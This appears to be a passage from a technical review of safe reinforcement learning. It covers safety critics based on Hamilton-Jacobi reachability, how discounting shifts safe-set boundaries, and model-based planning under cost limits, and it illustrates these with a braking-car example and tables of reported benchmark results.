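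Reinforcement learning handles larger problems, but it usually maximizes a sum, in which good values can offset a failure. Suppose the car is two cells from the wall at speed 3 and brakes as hard as it can. Its margins are 2, 0 and −1. Their sum is 1, which looks acceptable even though the car has crashed. Their minimum is −1, and larger margins at other times can't raise it. Using the minimum also means the designer doesn't have to decide how large a penalty a crash deserves.

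Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, therefore replaced the sum in Bellman's equation with a minimum:

V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min { g(s), max over actions of V(s′) }

With γ = 1, the first term disappears, and the value of a state is the lower of its own margin and the best value the agent can reach next. Fisac and colleagues checked the results of Q-learning with this update against analytic and numerical solutions. They also learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables.

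### The car's values from transitions alone

Let (3, 3) stand for the car three cells from the wall at speed 3. With γ = 1 and a step size of 1, the update for an observed transition is

Q(s, a) ← min { g(s), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }

If the car crashes, the episode ends and the agent uses the margin at the crash as the next state's value. Every Q-value starts at g(s), its highest possible value. Once the agent has tried every action often enough, the Q-values are as follows.

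| State | Margin | Brake | Keep speed | Speed up | Safety value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | – | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| (1, 2) | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| (3, 3) | 3 | 0 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −2 |
| (2, 3) | 2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

From (3, 3), braking leads through (1, 2) and (0, 1) to a stop at the wall, so the smallest margin is 0. From (2, 3), braking leads to (0, 2), where every action ends in a crash, and the mildest crash has a margin of −1. Both values agree with the braking formula, but the agent never used it. Each update needed only the current margin and the stored values at the state the car had just reached.

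The agent can learn that (3, 3) is safe from one run of hard braking. But to learn that (2, 3) is doomed, it has to try all three actions there and all three at (0, 2), and five of those six moves end in a crash.

A discount is still necessary because the undiscounted equation can have many solutions. For a car that stays at rest at the wall, the equation is V = min{0, V}, which any negative number satisfies. If a network starts with an estimate of −10, the update will never correct it. With γ = 0.9, the equation becomes V = 0.9 × min{0, V}, and its only solution is 0. Repeated updates then move the estimate from −10 to −9, then −8.1, and so on towards zero.

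In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) interpret γ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ, the episode ends immediately and only the current margin counts. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues had already used a different discount to obtain a unique solution in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*. Ganai and colleagues say the version from Fisac and colleagues converges faster.

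### Using a safety critic

A safety critic is a learned version of V or Q. If it scores only states, the agent needs a one-step model to predict the state each action leads to. A critic that scores actions doesn't need this model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) compares the two and finds that the action critic does better when outside forces or altered dynamics make the one-step model wrong.

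The critic can serve as a safety filter. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) describes the usual rule, in which the agent takes the proposed action if its score meets a threshold. Otherwise, a backup policy trained for safety chooses the action. With four cells left at speed 3, speeding up scores −3, keeping the same speed scores −1 and braking scores 1. A filter with a threshold just above zero would therefore make the car brake.

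Rao and colleagues point out that, in this arrangement, a task policy trained without regard to safety may keep pushing towards the boundary, which makes the filter's corrections jerky. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training the task policy with the filter already in place. The policy learns only from the task reward, but it can adapt to the filter's corrections because they are part of its training environment.

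The FAITH filter is a neural network that adds a correction to the proposed action. Its training favours small corrections but penalises actions that the critic predicts to be unsafe. If no action is safe, the same objective favours the one with the least predicted harm. On a simulated humanoid that had to walk without touching a protected area, FAITH reached a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the reward the robot earned without a filter. After a strong push, the robot fell away from the area instead of keeping its balance. The policies also ran on a real humanoid.

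A critic can also supply the cost in a constrained problem. This helps when violations come late, because the agent then incurs the cost when it enters a dangerous state instead of when it crashes. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) learned a critic from recordings of extreme driving. They turned its values into a cost and trained a driving policy with a PID-controlled multiplier, the method from the previous section. On slippery roads, in simulation and with a real vehicle, the policy reached its goal more often and kept larger safety margins than the baselines.

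### A remedy for failures at a zero limit

Multiplier methods lose their warning signal as violations become rare. In *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021) set the permitted cost to zero and trained CPO and the multiplier versions of PPO and TRPO on four Safety Gym tasks with the Point robot. None of the three settled on a policy without violations.

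Their remedy, safe set actor-critic (SSAC), uses a safety index φ that rises when the robot is near an obstacle or approaching it quickly:

φ = σ + d_minⁿ − dⁿ − k × (rate of change of d)

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, d_min is the smallest safe distance, and the designer chooses σ, n and k. An action is acceptable if the next index is below max{φ − η, 0}, where η is a small positive number. A high index must therefore fall, and a low one must not rise above zero. SSAC learns one network that predicts by how much each action would break this rule, and another that sets a separate multiplier for each state.

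SSAC had only a few violations early in training and none on any of the four tasks afterward. It earned less reward than some baselines, partly because those baselines drove straight through the hazards. In a simulated left turn at a junction, a cost rate of about 0.5% remained, which Ma and colleagues traced to other vehicles that occasionally drove into the car after it had stopped.

These results show that an ordinary model-free learner can do much better than an average-cost method at a zero limit. But SSAC learns only a one-step change, much like the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues, and relies on the designer's index to account for later steps and so rule out the doomed states. A simplified index for the car would be φ = kv − d. With k = 1, the index at (3, 3) is zero, but even full braking raises it to 1 at (1, 2), so the rule allows no action. With k = 2, braking always keeps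 the index at or below zero for speeds up to 3, but the car must then keep six cells clear at speed 3, twice its stopping distance. A suitable k depends on how well the car brakes, so choosing it requires some knowledge of the dynamics. Ma and colleagues suggest learning the index too.

### Reward and safety in one value

Rao and colleagues learn the long-term safety value from experience and use it to cap the value of each action. Leaving out disturbances and averages over chance, their joint value is

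Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) min{ r, g(s) } + γ min{ r + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′), Q_safe(s, a) }

The agent learns Q_safe, the critic for the current policy, at the same time, using the update from Fisac and colleagues. With γ close to 1, an action with an expected reward of 100 but a safety value of −1 has a joint value of about −1. A safe action worth 5 with a safety value above 5 therefore ranks higher.

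If the safety value is only 2, the cap distorts the comparison between safe actions, so the designer multiplies the margin by a large number K. With rewards up to 1, γ = 0.99 and a smallest safety value of 0.1 among the safe policies, the theorem requires a K of about 1,010.

The guarantees cover problems with finitely many states, actions and disturbances. Rao and colleagues prove that if learning settles close enough to a set of values whose best actions are all safe, it converges to the highest reward possible without leaving the safe set. The resulting policy avoids failure forever from any safe state, whatever the disturbances. The result also requires the safety critic to learn faster than the joint value. Rao and colleagues don't prove that learning gets close enough to those values from an arbitrary start.

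Another assumption is that any action with some chance of leaving the safe set has a negative safety value. This can easily fail when transitions are random. If an action leads to a margin of −1 with probability 1% and 1 otherwise, the average is 0.98, which looks safe. Ganai and colleagues describe a version for random environments that replaces the margin with a yes-or-no signal. The critic then estimates the lowest achievable probability of a violation, which is 1% in this example.

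For continuous tasks, Rao and colleagues built JointSAC, which uses neural networks. They tested it on three standard walking and balancing tasks and eight that limit a simulated robot's speed. An adversary tried to disturb the robot throughout. They trained each method five times on each task and tested each run for 300 episodes. The permitted cost was zero. The baselines were a safety filter that switches to a backup policy, two multiplier methods, and PCPO, a relative of CPO.

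| Method | Tasks with an average cost of 0.00 | Highest average cost on any task |
|---|---|---|
| JointSAC | 7 of 11 | 0.03 |
| Safety filter | 7 of 11 | 0.35 |
| PCPO | 2 of 11 | 1.00 |
| Soft actor-critic with a multiplier | 2 of 11 | 17.06 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0 of 11 | 152.87 |

JointSAC's worst average is about 45 units of cost over 1,500 episodes. Even an average that rounds to 0.00 could include up to seven units over that many episodes. PPO's highest figure probably comes from a single failed training run, because its five runs varied so widely.

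The safety filter was nearly as safe as JointSAC on most tasks, but JointSAC earned more reward on 10 of the 11, and more than three times as much on the two speed-limited Walker tasks. Combining the two values therefore most clearly improved performance within the limit. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the strict guarantee does not hold with neural networks and that a very large K can make learning unstable. Their method also needs a well-defined, continuous margin and must observe the full state.

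### Discounting moves the boundary

Discounting makes safety learning converge, but it also changes the learned values. In state (44, 10), the car cannot avoid a crash because it needs 45 cells to stop, so the undiscounted value is −1. The discounted update raises this value by giving weight to the large margins the car still has before the crash.

| γ | Discounted value of (44, 10) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12.6 |
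| 0.99 | 0.62 |
| 0.999 | −0.84 |

With γ = 0.9, a filter would treat a car that is certain to crash as having more than 12 cells to spare. Even γ = 0.99 gives the wrong sign. Raising γ further corrects the sign for this state but slows learning, because each pass may reduce the largest error by only 0.1%.

Hsu and colleagues avoid the dangerous kind of mistake by changing the task. Their agent has to reach a target without failing first, and its distance from the target counts against it until it arrives. For the car, the target could be a complete stop. With this change, the discounted set never includes a state from which the task is impossible, and it approaches the true set as γ approaches 1.

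El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, remove the shift itself. They multiply the margin at step t by γᵗ before taking the minimum. Because γᵗ is positive, this can't turn a failure into a success. With γ = 0.9, the value of (44, 10) becomes −0.39, which has the right sign. They prove that their operator has a unique solution with exactly the right boundary, and their numerical tests agree closely with classical reachability calculations. The proofs are for reaching a target, but they state that the same arguments work for avoiding one.

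An exact boundary can still be hard to learn because a network may have to distinguish tiny differences in value. Over an unlimited horizon, every safe state has a value of 0 under this definition, while a state that will inevitably violate the limit by 1 after 100 steps has a value of about −0.00003. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a discounted yes-or-no value with a similar property. In a deterministic environment, an agent that reaches a safe region after N steps gets βᴺ, with β between 0 and 1, and an agent that never reaches it gets zero. βᴺ is always positive, but it approaches zero as N grows. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) avoids discounting by learning over a limited horizon.

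### Where the critic has to be right

Most errors in a learned critic come from the data. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a robot that has to handle a bag safely. If the training data come from a policy that only tries to stay safe, the robot may never grasp the bag. The critic then learns how safe that cautious policy is, but it has hardly any data on actions such as dragging the bag along the table, which a filter has to judge when the task policy proposes them.

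Zhang and colleagues keep old unsafe and near-boundary transitions in FAITH's memory for this reason, and sometimes let the backup policy act during training. They still describe the critic as an estimate rather than a certificate. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* instead corrects errors during use. After each step, the agent compares the critic's prediction with a new target calculated from the state it reached, and uses the error to help decide whether to switch to the backup policy. The correction can come too late if the first large error leads the agent into a state where it can no longer avoid failure.

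However, a critic doesn't have to be accurate everywhere. A filter for a fixed policy only has to permit the safe action nearest to each proposed action and exclude any unsafe action at least as close. Massiani and colleagues use the term "critical set" for unsafe actions in states that are still safe.

The agent also doesn't need extra random exploration. If it follows its policy and the current filter, it keeps trying critical actions until it learns to exclude them. Massiani and colleagues tested this on a toy hovercraft with one state variable and one action. After 20 episodes and 196 steps, the learned policy was safe from nearly every state in the safe set. Its actions differed from the best safe ones by 2% of the action range on average, even though the filter still missed 43% of the safe state-action pairs. The hovercraft failed four times, last in episode 15.

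When the proposed actions were random, every unsafe action in a safe state was critical, and the filter had to learn almost the whole boundary. A learning agent is somewhere in between. The critical set changes as its policy changes during training, so a critic that was good enough for an earlier policy may be wrong about an action that the current one has just begun to propose. Massiani and colleagues leave open how much more data this requires.

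### A prediction of one event

With a safety critic, an agent can respect a limit without learning to predict next states, even when early actions determine whether it will violate that limit. The critic only has to predict a single number: how close the agent will come to failure if it acts as well as possible, or if it follows its current policy. It therefore predicts one event under one set of dynamics.

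The value −1 for (2, 3) doesn't record that braking leads to (0, 2). Suppose the owner adds a rule that the car must not exceed speed 1 within two cells of the wall. The state (3, 3) is now doomed, because braking takes the car to (1, 2), which breaks the rule, but the critic still gives (3, 3) its old safety value of 0. If the agent kept its transitions, it could recalculate their margins and retrain the critic without driving. If the road freezes, the old transitions are wrong too, and the critic has no separate estimate of how well the brakes work that the agent could correct.

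## Using a learned model to plan within constraints

An agent with a dynamics model can apply a new rule, such as a speed limit near the wall, to predicted states without retraining a critic. It can use the model either to generate training data or to plan before each action. Agents that do either have come close to a cost limit with much less experience than model-free agents, although few of the comparisons are fully fair.

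### Practising in the model

The clearest test keeps the learning method the same and changes only where the practice data come from. Jayant and Bhatnagar, in *Model-based Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via a Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithm* (2022), took PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and added a learned model. Their agent works in cycles:

1. It acts in the real environment with its current policy and records the transitions.
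2. It trains several neural networks to predict the next state. The networks start from different random weights, which makes them less likely to share the same errors.
3. It practises in short imagined runs, picking one of the networks at random for each step, and uses the results to update the policy and the multiplier.
4. It counts how many of the networks predict more reward for the new policy than for the old one. If enough of them do, it keeps practising. Otherwise it goes back to the real environment for new data.

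As in MBPO, the runs are short to limit prediction errors, so each one includes only part of an episode's cost. If an episode is ten times as long as an imagined run, a run contains only about a tenth of the episode's cost. Shrinking the limit by the same factor, for example from 18 to 1.8, corrects for the difference in length. Jayant and Bhatnagar found that their agent still broke the real limit, because the model's errors also affected the cost estimates. They therefore tightened the limit further, by a factor they chose by experiment. If they made it too strict, the agent earned little reward.

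Jayant and Bhatnagar tested the method on two Safety Gym tasks with extra hazards and a cost limit of 18, using eight training runs for each. With the model, the agent took 450,000 real steps to reach the reward that the model-free version reached after about 2 million. Overall, they report that the model reduced the number of real steps needed by a factor of three to four and hazard violations before convergence by about 60%.

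The agent with the model had 40% as many violations as the one without it, but in only a quarter to a third as many steps, so its violation rate per step was 20–60% higher. It had fewer violations in total because the model shortened training. Both agents ended with policies that met the limit, so in these tasks the model reduced the data needed and the number of violations but wasn't necessary for a safe result.

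The tasks also used a description of the state that made the dynamics easier to learn. The method had more trouble on the four-legged Doggo robot. Jayant and Bhatnagar point out that a constrained agent explores less, so its model has less varied data to learn from.

Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021), in *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, had found a similar pattern with CPO. On simulated walking robots, a learned model cut the number of real steps by a factor of 10 to 20, while the policies met their limits about as well as model-free ones. They also proved a bound on how far the model can mislead the learner. When the policy changes, its true expected cost rises by at most the predicted amount plus a penalty of

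4δε/(1 − γ), where ε = ε_π ε_m + γ(ε_π² + 2ε_π ε_m)/(1 − γ)

Here ε_π is the largest change in the policy's action probabilities in any state, ε_m is the model's largest error in the transition probabilities, and δ is the largest difference between successive estimates of future cost, after accounting for the cost incurred between them. If γ = 0.99, δ = 1 and both errors are 1%, the penalty is about 12. Safety Gym's usual limit of 25 unsafe steps in 1,000 corresponds to a discounted cost of about 2.5, so a guarantee would require a far more accurate model. Zanger and colleagues replaced the largest errors with averages, which gives a usable algorithm but only approximate safety.

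### Planning under a cost limit

Practice leaves the agent with a policy that acts without consulting the model. A planner instead checks the predicted cost of its actions just before it takes them. The standard procedure is the constrained cross-entropy method, which Min Wen and Ufuk Topcu introduced in 2018. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, combined it with a world model that can learn from camera images. At every step, the planner does the following:

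1. It starts with an average and a spread for each action over the next 15 steps.
2. It samples 500 sequences of actions from these distributions.
3. It uses the world model to predict the reward and cost of each sequence.
4. It discards the sequences whose cost is over the limit and ranks the rest by reward. If too few are within the limit, it ranks all of them by cost, lowest first.
5. It resets the averages and spreads to match the best sequences, then returns to step 2. It stops after six rounds.
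6. It draws a sequence from the final distributions, carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again.

SafeDreamer plans 15 steps ahead, but its cost limit applies to a whole episode, so it scales the plan's predicted cost up to the length of the episode. In a 1,000-step episode, one unsafe step in the plan counts as a cost of 1,000/15, or about 67. This is far above the limit of 2 that Huang and colleagues used with images, so the planner rejects the plan. They didn't set the limit to zero because a learned model predicts a small cost even in a safe state, so a limit of zero could rule out every plan.

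### Costs beyond the horizon

As the earlier car example showed, a planner can miss a violation that comes after its last step. Suppose the car is 15 cells from the wall at speed 5, and its planner looks three steps ahead. One plan is to speed up to 6, then brake to 5 and to 4. The car would cover exactly 15 cells and reach the wall without hitting it, so the planner predicts no violation. But after the first move, the car has 9 cells left at speed 6 and needs 15 to stop, so it will hit the wall even if it plans again.

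A longer horizon would reveal the crash, but the planner would have to search through longer sequences and trust predictions further ahead. The usual alternative is to add a learned cost value at the end of the plan:

predicted cost = c₀ + γc₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹c_{H−1} + γᴴ × (cost value of the final state)

The cost value estimates the total discounted cost after the plan ends. The car's plan ends at the wall at speed 4, where the next move causes a crash. If a crash has a cost of 1 and γ is close to 1, including the cost value raises the plan's total from zero to about 1, and a limit below that excludes the plan. A different plan, with speeds of 5, 4 and 3, leaves the car at speed 3 with three free cells ahead, just enough to stop, so its final cost value is zero. The agent therefore uses the model for the next few steps and something like a safety critic for the rest.

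A planner needs a cost value even when its model is accurate. Huang and colleagues also tested a 15-step planner that used the real simulator as its model but had no value estimates. It had difficulty staying safe on PointButton1, where the robot presses buttons among moving obstacles. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the missing cost value, but a weaker search may also have contributed, because the slow simulator limited the planner to comparing 150 sequences per round.

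### SafeDreamer

SafeDreamer has three versions. The first plans as described above, the second also uses a cost value and a Lagrange multiplier to rank the plans, and the third uses the model only for training. Huang and colleagues tested them on five tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with camera images as input. After 2 million steps, the third version earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier model-based method, with 94.3% lower cost.

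With a good model, an agent can avoid violating constraints and lose very little reward. In a racing game where the agent was supposed to avoid skidding, a wheel skidded on an average of 0.04 steps per episode with SafeDreamer, compared with 580 with DreamerV3, which does not take skidding into account. SafeDreamer's reward was only 1.5% lower.

Whether planning or practice worked better depended on the task. Planning earned more reward on PointButton1, perhaps because the agent could predict where the obstacles would move. Practice did better at pushing a box. The robot pushes best by wedging its head into a gap in the box, and the planners rarely found this technique in the short time they had to search.

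### A limit that follows the policy

Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, found that a fixed limit for the planner is hard to choose. Their method, SPOWL, builds on TD-MPC2 and plans only three steps ahead. They first tried fixed limits with and without a cost value at the end of the plan.

Without a cost value, the planner often detected hazards too late. Even a limit of one violation per three-step plan allows about 70 in an episode of 200 steps, and limits small enough to keep the agent safe left it with little reward. With a cost value, almost no plan met the limit early in training, because the policy was still unsafe and the estimated future cost was high everywhere. Rewards began to rise only once the estimates had fallen below the limit. Looser limits let the agent learn sooner but led to many more violations.

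SPOWL instead compares each plan with what its policy would do. The policy learns with a form of Lagrangian method and a very low cost limit. The planner simulates several runs of this policy and averages their predicted reward and cost, then considers only plans with at least that much reward and no more than that cost. If the policy's runs average a reward of 5 and a cost of 2, the planner would consider a plan with a reward of 6 and a cost of 1, but not one with a reward of 8 and a cost of 3, or one with a reward of 4 and no cost.

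Before acting, the agent uses its learned values to make a similar comparison between the planned action and the policy's own action. It takes the planned action only if that action is at least as good on both. In the tests, more than 60% of actions came from the planner. The rule protects the agent from plans that look worse than its policy, but it sets no fixed limit, so an unsafe policy can still lead to unsafe plans.

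### The comparison at 5 million steps

Latyshev and colleagues compared SPOWL with six other agents on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, giving each agent 5 million steps. The table shows the average reward and cost per episode on PointGoal1, where the Point robot has to reach a series of goals without entering hazard zones. CVPO is a model-free method that reuses old experience.

| Method | Learned model | Reward | Cost |
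|---|---|---|---|
| SPOWL | Yes | 26.9 | 1.5 |
| TD-MPC2, no limit | Yes | 27.5 | 52.3 |
| SafeDreamer | Yes | 12.0 | 10.3 |
| PPO with a multiplier, limit 2 | No | 8.5 | 13.5 |
| PPO with a multiplier, limit 25 | No | 14.5 | 19.7 |
| CPO, limit 25 | No | 19.2 | 31.0 |
| CVPO, limit 25 | No | 15.3 | 22.9 |

SPOWL earned about 2% less reward than TD-MPC2 and incurred 97% less cost. This comparison is the most informative in the table because SPOWL is built on TD-MPC2. It shows that a learned model doesn't make an agent safe unless the agent also uses it to enforce a limit. SPOWL gave up more reward on other tasks, earning 36% less than TD-MPC2 with a four-legged Ant robot and 70% less on PointButton1, where its cost was still 5.4.

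The gap between SPOWL and the model-free methods is harder to interpret. Three of the four model-free agents had a cost limit of 25, and two of those stayed within it, so their higher costs were permitted. Only PPO with a limit of 2 had a comparably strict target, and it exceeded that limit. PPO and CPO also discard each batch of experience after an update, so training for 5 million steps puts them at a disadvantage.

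SafeDreamer's result needs similar care because Latyshev and colleagues gave every agent lists of sensor readings, while most of SafeDreamer's published tests use images. SafeDreamer did much worse in their comparison than Huang and colleagues had reported for their own PointGoal1 test with numerical input, where they had adapted the state description to help the model learn.

Latyshev and colleagues write that model-free algorithms learned DoggoGoal1 successfully, but their table lists a reward of 0 for all of them. SPOWL earned a reward of 19.0 on this task with a cost of 0.3.

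Newer results suggest that the table understates what model-free methods can do. On a version of PointGoal1, *SGPC* (2026) reports a reward of 25.8 and a cost of 7.3 for CVPO, and 22.7 and 4.1 for TD3 with a multiplier. These experiments are separate from those in the table, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, and the costs varied a lot between runs. Still, without a learned model, these agents earned nearly as much reward as SPOWL at a small fraction of TD-MPC2's cost.

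### Two comparisons from 2026

*SafeDojo* (2026) compares model-based and model-free training for robot policies that act on camera images and a written instruction. All the agents started from the same policy, trained on collision-free demonstrations. The SafeDojo agent then trained in a learned video model, with a Lagrange multiplier on the predicted risk of contact. The main model-free baseline, SafeVLA, was also trained under a cost constraint. The table shows how often the simulated robots completed their task without touching an obstacle.

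| Method | Obstacles near the target, as in training | Obstacles in new places along the path |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 39.00% | 43.38% |
| SafeVLA, model-free with a constraint | 45.00% | 49.50% |
| WMPO, learned model without a constraint | 44.88% | 46.12% |
| SafeDojo, learned model with a constraint | 53.25% | 49.62% |

The model helped clearly on the familiar layouts but barely on the new ones. It also doesn't seem to have helped mainly by forecasting collisions. SafeDojo judges the risk of contact from the current situation and the next eight proposed actions. In a test on one task, adding the model's predicted future states raised the safe success rate only from 48% to 50%, while overall success fell from 60% to 58%.

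In the other comparison, from *Closed-form Action Projection for Constrained World Model Planning in Robotics*, Bagci, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to assemble parts without exceeding a contact force of 5 newtons. The limit doesn't depend on a learned model, because the equations of the arm's controller show how much force each action will command. If an action a produces a force of 1 + 4a newtons in some direction, and the permitted force in that direction is 2.4, then a must lie between −0.85 and 0.35, and a projection corrects any other value. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded within the force limit.

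| Method | Inserting a peg | Meshing gears | Threading a nut |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PPO with projection | 78.0% | 94.7% | 61.4% |
| TD-MPC2 with projection | 98.1% | 94.8% | 89.2% |

Without the projection, both agents completed nearly all their tasks but almost always pressed too hard. With it, both did well, and the planner needed only a quarter as much practice. The planner's lead in the table is partly due to its depth camera, which PPO didn't have. Without the camera, the planner's success rate at inserting the peg fell to 85.2%. In a separate test with three training runs per method, the two also had nearly equal success rates at threading the nut, 89.9% for the planner and 87.6% for PPO.

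Staying within a force limit still depends on earlier actions, because an arm that moves too fast can't stop before it hits the part. Bagci and colleagues therefore used a speed limit that tightens as the arm gets closer, much like the stored braking table for the car. When they removed the speed limit, the planner's success rate within the force limit on the peg task fell from 97.6% to 59.1%, and retraining the planner without the speed limit didn't help.

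### Small errors near the boundary

A model accurate enough for earning reward may not be accurate enough for respecting a limit. Suppose the car's model predicts every move to be 10% shorter than it really is. This hardly affects which of two routes looks faster. But at speed 10, the car needs 45 cells to stop, and the model predicts 40.5. With 41 cells left, the planner would classify the car as safe when a crash is already certain.

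Planning makes such errors more harmful, as it did with MR.Q's overestimated values. Suppose 250 of 500 candidate plans cut through a hazard and earn more reward than any safe plan. If the model has an independent 1% chance of missing the hazard in each of those 250, there is a 92% chance that at least one dangerous plan seems to be within the limit. A planner that picks the highest-reward plan that seems to be within the limit will then choose a dangerous one. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), lists this tendency to favour over-optimistic predictions among the main risks of world models, along with errors that accumulate over long predictions.

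SPOWL's comparison with its policy is one defence, since it limits how often the agent relies on a plan. Another is to train several cost estimators and combine them. Latyshev and colleagues found that the way of combining them matters. When they used the lowest estimate in training, the agent underestimated its future costs and had dangerous violations. Using the highest made it too cautious to earn much reward, and the average worked best. (The next section covers planners that avoid actions on which their models disagree.)

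### Too few dangerous examples

A model learns about hazards from examples of unsafe steps, which a careful agent rarely collects. SPOWL's average cost during training on PointGoal1 was 0.0133 per step. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, about one step in 75 was unsafe, and a cost model that always predicted zero would be right almost 99% of the time. Latyshev and colleagues found that this imbalance slowed cost learning and made early predictions too optimistic. They acknowledge that SPOWL may violate limits early in training, before it has a good policy.

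SafeDojo avoids the shortage by collecting the dangerous examples in a simulator. For each group of tasks, the model and the contact predictor learned from 750 runs with a collision and 750 without. The real robot then needed only collision-free demonstrations. But this requires a simulator that reproduces the relevant collisions, and a model-free agent could practise in that simulator too.

### Hazards the sensors don't reveal

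More data won't help if the observations leave out the quantity that matters. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies this with a real robot arm and distinguishes two problems. The agent may be unable to tell whether it is currently violating a safety constraint (an estimation gap), or it may recognise a violation once it happens but be unable to predict it (a prediction gap).

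In an experiment designed to create an estimation gap, a robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate. A safety filter, using a critic trained inside a world model, had to lift the pan before the wax went above 72 °C. The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials when it had both a colour camera and an infrared camera, but failed in 17 with the colour camera alone.

Accuracy alone could have hidden the problem. A simple classifier using only the colour images still labelled 87% of them correctly as safe or unsafe, largely because most were safe. Kim and colleagues therefore estimated how much each kind of image reduces uncertainty about safety. The colour images reduced it by about 22% and the infrared images by 80%.

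In the test of the prediction gap, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A colour camera shows rice on the table but not inside the bottle. In 50 trials with a full bottle, a model that used only this camera predicted a spill chance below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger made this mistake only once.

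Kim and colleagues found a partial remedy for each gap. For the wax, they trained the world model to predict the infrared image from the colour image, then ran the robot with only the colour camera. The filter now lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It had learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but it still had no temperature readings, so it often lifted the pan earlier than necessary.

For the rice, they kept the model unchanged and adjusted the level of predicted risk at which the robot stops pouring. Using the 50 recorded spills, they set this threshold so that the robot would allow about 12% of the movements that cause a spill. This required a threshold of 2% for the model with only a camera and 24% for the model with touch.

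| | Camera only | Camera and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Full bottle: robot spills the rice | 14% | 14% |
| Empty bottle: robot completes the harmless movement | 18% | 60% |

Both robots were now equally safe, but the one without touch also refused most harmless movements. A model-free safety critic that learned from the same camera images would have the same problem, because the images don't show whether the bottle is full. The guarantee also assumes that future trials resemble the recorded ones.

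## Avoiding violations while still learning

Most of the agents described so far learned which actions were dangerous partly by taking them. On a real vehicle, even one failure may be unacceptable, so the agent has to respect its safety limits from the first step, when it has the least experience.

### What must be known before the first step

Some of the necessary knowledge has to come from outside. Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024), in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, proved this for systems of the form

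rate of change of x = f(x) + g(x)u

Here x is the state, u is the action, f describes how the state drifts on its own, and g describes how the action changes it. The controller is given g and the boundary of the safe region, but not f. The theorem shows that the controller can't guarantee zero violations if it observes only the current state, however it chooses its actions.

For the proof, suppose the state is on the boundary and the controller picks an action. Since f could be anything, some possible system has a drift that overcomes that action and pushes the state out. For example, a robot at a cliff edge may push back with a force of 10 while the wind pushes with 11. Pushing with 20 is no safer, because the robot can't infer the wind's force from a single position, and that force could be 21.

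A second observation is enough to change this, however soon it follows the first. From two nearby states, the controller can estimate how fast the state is moving, drift included, and adjust its last action until the state turns back. In one test, the true system was 1.5x + u, the safe range was −0.2 to 0.2, and the existing controller used u = −x. At x = 0.2, this controller applies −0.2, and the state moves outwards at 0.1. Changing the action by −0.15 makes the state move back at 0.05, and the controller can calculate this change without knowing the coefficient 1.5. Five adaptive methods in the same test needed more data before they behaved safely.

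A controller can therefore avoid violations with very little of a model. This one needs only the direction in which each action pushes the state and fixed bounds on how strongly. It can't predict where the system will be in a second. However, the companion theorem assumes that there is no noise and that actions can push the state in every direction with unlimited force. Such a system has no doomed states, because a large enough push always stops it at the boundary. The braking car from earlier sections has limited brakes, so measuring its motion doesn't help once it is at the wall with speed 2.

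Ray, Nakahira and Kar also added their correction to REINFORCE and trained a simulated vehicle to turn right. In ten runs of 500 episodes, the vehicle never left the safe region, while one trained with CPO sometimes did. The theorem didn't cover this vehicle, which had four state variables and one limited steering input. The correction probably worked because the safety limit applied only to turning speed and sideways speed, which steering affects immediately.

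When actions take longer to have an effect, the designer has to supply other knowledge. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls safe exploration without prior knowledge ill-posed, because nobody can certify a policy as safe without some assumption about the dynamics. Designers usually supply a cautious policy, recorded data, or a simulator with a known margin of error.

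### Optimistic about reward, pessimistic about safety

Model-based methods extend this starting knowledge by keeping track of model uncertainty. Some use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every prediction an error bar, which is narrow near observed data and wide elsewhere. Others train an ensemble of neural networks and use their disagreement as the error bar. Either way, the agent has a range of plausible models instead of one, and it typically repeats these steps:

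1. It rules out every policy that would break the limit in any plausible model.
2. Among the remaining policies, it picks one that could earn a high reward or that visits situations where the model is uncertain.
3. It runs this policy, adds the new data and narrows the range of models.

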